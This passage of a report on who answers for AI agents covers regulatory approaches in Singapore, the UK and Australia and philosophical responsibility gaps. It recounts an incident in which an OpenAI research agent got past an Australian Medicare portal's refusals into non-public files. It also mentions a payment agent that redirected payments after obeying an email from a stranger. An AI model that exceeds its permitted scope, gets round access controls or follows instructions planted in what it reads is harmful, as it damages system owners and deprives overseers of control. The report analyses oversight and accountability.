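The framework also covers companies that buy their agents from someone else. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. If the manufacturer were in Singapore, buying the agent wouldn't transfer that accountability to the vendor.

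The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on existing duties. Under its Senior Managers Regime, named individuals answer for defined parts of a financial firm. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can act against a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it, even if the manager didn't cause the breach. The regime therefore separates causing a breach from answering for it, two of the meanings of "responsible" that companies tend to confuse.

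The FCA hasn't required firms to appoint a manager specifically for AI. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects responsibility for AI to fall on the chief operations function in many firms, since that function normally covers technology. In June 2026, FCA staff said they wouldn't introduce new regulations for AI but would publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year. FOW (2026), a trade publication, reports that FCA staff were discussing with firms how to oversee AI systems and explain the systems' decisions. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), advises firms to be ready to show evidence of how their AI governance works in practice.

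A chief operations officer can't personally know what each of 300 agents may do. In *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to appoint a named executive for AI risks. That executive needs owners below them who know the individual agents. The manufacturer has one payment agent, so the finance director and one owner are enough.

### The Medicare portal

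In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The times below are for eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent gained access.

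| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, notice the email |
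| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it |

The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information it did open included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and ministers called the impact minor.

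OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the incident before telling anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and called the response "not good enough". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* quotes his explanation that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

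Judging from these accounts, at least four duties had no effective owner:

- Watching the agent while it worked. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old runs. Kwon said that it now monitors models in real time during tests.
- Deciding when to notify. People were investigating, but apparently nobody had to send a warning by a certain date. OpenAI now intends to notify those affected before it fully understands an incident.
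- Choosing whom to notify. The email went to a public inbox, and the government was a second audience that nobody seems to have been responsible for.
- Passing the warning upwards. Services Australia checked the inbox daily, but it took more than a week for the news to reach the people who had to respond nationally.

Either organisation may have assigned some of these duties on paper and then failed to carry them out. The portal's own monitoring also failed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems hadn't detected the breach.

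An authority record would have helped with some of this. If OpenAI had recorded that the agent could read public web pages for a research task, software could have compared its requests with that limit and raised an alarm in June. The record would also have named someone to call. Stopping the agent would still have required a check outside the model, because the agent had already found a way round the portal's refusals. OpenAI also couldn't have authorised access to the files, because they belonged to the Australian government.

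The usual fields of such a record also concern the organisation that uses the agent. They don't include who has to warn an outsider or how quickly. The manufacturer should add both to its register, along with contact details for its bank and main suppliers. A yearly test message to those contacts would show whether anyone reads messages sent to them.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another concerns a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes as covering a company that develops a harmful model and doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts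 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review itself creates no reporting duty and sets no start date.

It is unclear whether anyone broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the breach as legal under current law, but it also reports that the police hadn't investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation doesn't show that the breach was lawful. The proposed offence would avoid some of the difficulty, because a prosecutor could look at what the company did to prevent harm instead of having to attribute a guilty intention to a program.

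### Blaming whoever clicked "approve"

Assigning duties more precisely can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

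One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Many accounts blamed the pilots. Elish argues that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

The manufacturer's new record could produce the same result. It requires an employee to check each new bank account with the supplier. If a fraud gets through anyway, the log will contain that employee's name, the time and a click, but not the fact that the employee had 40 accounts to check that afternoon or that the supplier's telephone number came from the fraudster's email.

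A company can answer part of this objection by recording the manager's decisions as well as the employee's approval. The copy of the approval screen shows what the employee knew, and the company can also record who designed the check, how much time it allowed and how many requests each employee received.

The company should also find out how well people in general do the task. In the Claude Code experiment described earlier, about six testers in seven let a plainly dangerous command through. If most people would have approved a request, one employee's approval is evidence about the screen much more than about the employee. The manufacturer can test its own check by occasionally inserting a harmless false request. If most employees miss it, whoever designed the check has to answer for that.

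More records won't help if the investigator looks no further than the last person named in them. The clerk's manager has a motive to stop there when investigating a process the manager designed, so someone outside the accounts department should investigate. The clerk also needs to be able to refuse a payment. A clerk who is reprimanded for every late payment isn't free to hold one back, even if the authority record allows it, and shouldn't be blamed for letting it through.

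### Can anyone answer for a learning system?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raises a more basic objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that it is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine only if they could know how it would behave and had control over it. The makers and users of a learning machine can't predict what it will do after it has learned from experience, so nobody has enough control to deserve blame. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines or accept that its ordinary ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

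The objection is about blame and has much less force against the other duties. The finance director can explain how the company supervised the agent even if she couldn't have predicted its behaviour. The company can also compensate a supplier without being at fault, as employers in many legal systems do when an employee causes harm at work. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) also distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, but it treats the four as connected and criticises remedies that address only one. It proposes that designers keep the whole system of people and machines under "meaningful human control".

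Blame doesn't always require a precise prediction either. People at the manufacturer could have known that strangers wrote to the mailbox, that language models sometimes follow strangers' instructions, and that the account could redirect payments, even though nobody there could have known which email the agent would obey, or when. People decide whether to give an unpredictable system dangerous permissions, and they can be careless in that decision, just as someone can be careless in leaving a loaded van unlocked overnight without knowing who will steal from it.

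Matthias's description also fits the payment agent only in part. Nothing suggests that its model changed between launch and the fraud. Its permissions and the contents of its memory did change, but the company could have inspected both, and the migration note was a sentence in plain English.

His argument is stronger when an agent does something that nobody had reason to expect, even roughly. Despite sensible limits and monitoring, an agent might find an unknown flaw in another organisation's system while doing a harmless task. The company that ran the agent should still report the incident and pay for the damage, but it may be wrong to single out an employee for blame. John Danaher (2016) uses the term "retribution gap" for the frustration of people who look for someone who deserves punishment and find nobody. An organisation facing that frustration may be tempted to blame whoever clicked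 "approve".

That excuse weakens with each similar incident. After the Medicare breach, a company that lets an agent search government websites can no longer claim it couldn't have foreseen that the agent might try to get past a refusal. The manufacturer is in the same position with bank details. If its next agent redirects a payment after reading an email, somebody there will have had the knowledge and authority to prevent it, and the register should name that person.
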